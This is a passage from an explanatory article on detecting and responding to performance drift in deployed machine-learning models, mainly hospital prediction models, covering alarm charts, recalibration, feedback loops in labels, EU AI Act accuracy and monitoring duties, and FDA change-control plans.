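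With an alarm threshold of 3.9, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 7,700 cases, the same rate as testing successive batches of 380 at the 5% level. It detects a fall in accuracy to 92% after about 380 cases on average, compared with 480 or more for repeated batches. The advantage is much greater if accuracy falls to 80%. The chart then raises an alarm after about 60 cases, or three weeks, while a monitor that tests only full batches may take 19 weeks.

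A failure in a small group takes even longer to notice. If accuracy falls from 95% to 50% for 5% of patients, overall accuracy falls by only 2.25 points, and a sample of 20 a week contains about one patient from that group. The labelled cases may also be unrepresentative. If doctors order follow-up tests only for patients the model flags, the labelled data will include its false alarms but not the patients it missed.

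Complaints and accident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but only after someone has been harmed and has connected the harm with the software, which many people never do. Reports also rarely include how often a system was used, so ten reports may come from a thousand uses or from a million. In 2025 Boris Babic and colleagues examined how the main US database of adverse events covers about 950 medical devices with AI functions, and judged the reporting system inadequate for assessing the devices' safety.

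### Choosing a response

A drift alarm may show only that something has changed. *FMMO* (2026) therefore combines drift tests with estimates of the model's performance and a record of how strongly each feature affects its predictions, which gives staff a place to start looking.

Teams should check the data before changing the model. If a temperature feed has switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit, retraining would fit the model to the mistake, and the model would fail again once someone corrected the feed.

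While the cause is unknown, the quickest protection is often to limit where the system is used. A hospital could send every image from a new scanner to a radiologist, much as Waymo took its cars off freeways. Rolling back to an earlier version is also quick, but it helps only if an update caused the problem. If the patients or the equipment have changed, the earlier version will probably have the same weakness.

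Recalibration adjusts the model's probabilities without changing what it has learned about the inputs. Under label shift, the correction applies Bayes' rule with the new prevalence, as for the screening test. If prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, every patient's odds of disease shrink by a factor of 11, so a 50% chance becomes about 8%.

Concept shift usually requires retraining the model on new labels, and the new version needs its own stress tests. Teams can run it alongside the old version for a few weeks, without acting on its answers, to see where the two versions' answers differ before the new one can affect anyone.

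### How updating can make things worse

A network that trains only on recent data can lose what it learned before. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to a number and then trained it to add two. It quickly lost the first skill. A driving model retrained each summer on the last few months of data could similarly lose its ability to handle snow, and a test set from those months would not reveal the loss. Mixing old examples into the new training data helps, as does requiring every version to pass a permanent test set of old cases.

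An update can also help one group and harm another. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 93% for 80% of patients and falls from 88% to 80% for the rest. Overall accuracy rises from 89.6% to 90.4%, so a team that checks only the average will release the update. New errors can be harmful even when the total number of errors falls. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that a more accurate update can make a person and a model less accurate as a team, because the person still trusts the model in cases where it used to be right but is now wrong.

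The hardest problem to correct is a model that influences its own labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without help. A model flags 80 of those 100, along with 120 others. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 60 of the 80 from deteriorating.

| | If nobody acts on the alerts | In the hospital's records after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 40 |
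| Of those, flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Share of alerts that seem correct | 40% | 10% |

The model has helped prevent 60% of the harm, but a monitor would report a serious failure. Rolling the model back would take that protection away from patients. Retraining on these records could be even worse, because the new model would learn that patients with the old warning signs usually do well.

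Treatment could hide a patient's risk in hospital records even before anyone used AI alerts. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model from the 1990s that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors had known that these patients were in danger and sent them straight to intensive care, where many recovered. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have denied these patients the care that made them less likely to die.

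Akhil Vaid and colleagues tested the effect of AI alerts in 2023, using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They simulated doctors acting on a model's predictions of death, with varying success, and then retrained the model on the altered records. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, specificity fell by 9% to 39% after a single retraining. Acting on one model's predictions could also distort the data used to train another. A mortality model built after doctors had begun acting on predictions of kidney injury lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Because the treatment effects were simulated, these figures indicate how large the problem could become but don't measure its size in practice.

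A hospital can estimate the damage more easily if it records which alerts staff acted on. It could also withhold alerts for a small random group of patients and use their outcomes to judge the model, but this is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts help.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act applies its main technical requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. *Article 15* requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their life. It sets no minimum score, but providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

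High-risk systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. A fallback is one way to achieve this but is not required, since the article says only that technical redundancy "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article's rule on feedback loops is stricter but covers only systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A hospital model with fixed parameters seems to fall outside this rule, even if its alerts distort the data for the next version. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) links the robustness requirement to distribution shift, such as that caused by a new X-ray machine, and includes feedback loops among the causes of shift.

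None of Article 15 applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This gives some providers a reason to leave an ageing model unchanged. One cause of the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the expected standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

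The European Commission's *Article 72* page, which covers monitoring, says providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, which would cover the two hospital models in Vaid's simulation. One purpose, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, is to take corrective action in time.

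The 2026 amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 72. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, lists the article's monitoring duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for some AI in regulated products. The duty probably has little practical effect for now, because providers must monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. It had also not yet published its final guidance on reporting serious incidents when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* described the amendment.

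### Approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before making a significant change, which can discourage it from updating a model that has drifted. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get planned changes approved together with the original device.

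A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) describes the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The method covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and how updates reach users, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a model each year on images from new scanners and release the retrained model only if sensitivity stays above 90% in every age group.

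If a change follows the plan, the manufacturer documents it and needs no new submission. Under an earlier version of the guidance, which the FDA issued in December 2024, a retrained model that misses its performance target may count as a deviation, and a significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission. Selling a device that deviates from its plan would generally break federal law. The guidance also recommends using labels to inform users about the plan and about changes that affect performance.

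These plans make it easier to respond to shifts that the manufacturer expected, but they are optional and help much less with shifts that nobody foresaw. They are a way to get changes to a device approved, so a manufacturer still needs some other way to find out that a change is necessary.

### How much monitoring takes place

In 2018 Rabanser and colleagues wrote that machine-learning systems in practice rarely checked incoming data for shift. Later surveys suggest that checks of some kind have become common in American hospitals. Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. In a federal survey for 2024, about four in five hospitals that used predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored it after introducing it.

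This is an improvement on the years when hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis model before outsiders tested it. But the answers are self-reported and do not show how often hospitals check their models or how many cases they label. A hospital that checked 50 cases a year could truthfully say that it monitors its model. It would probably notice a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85%, but would usually miss a fall to 92%.
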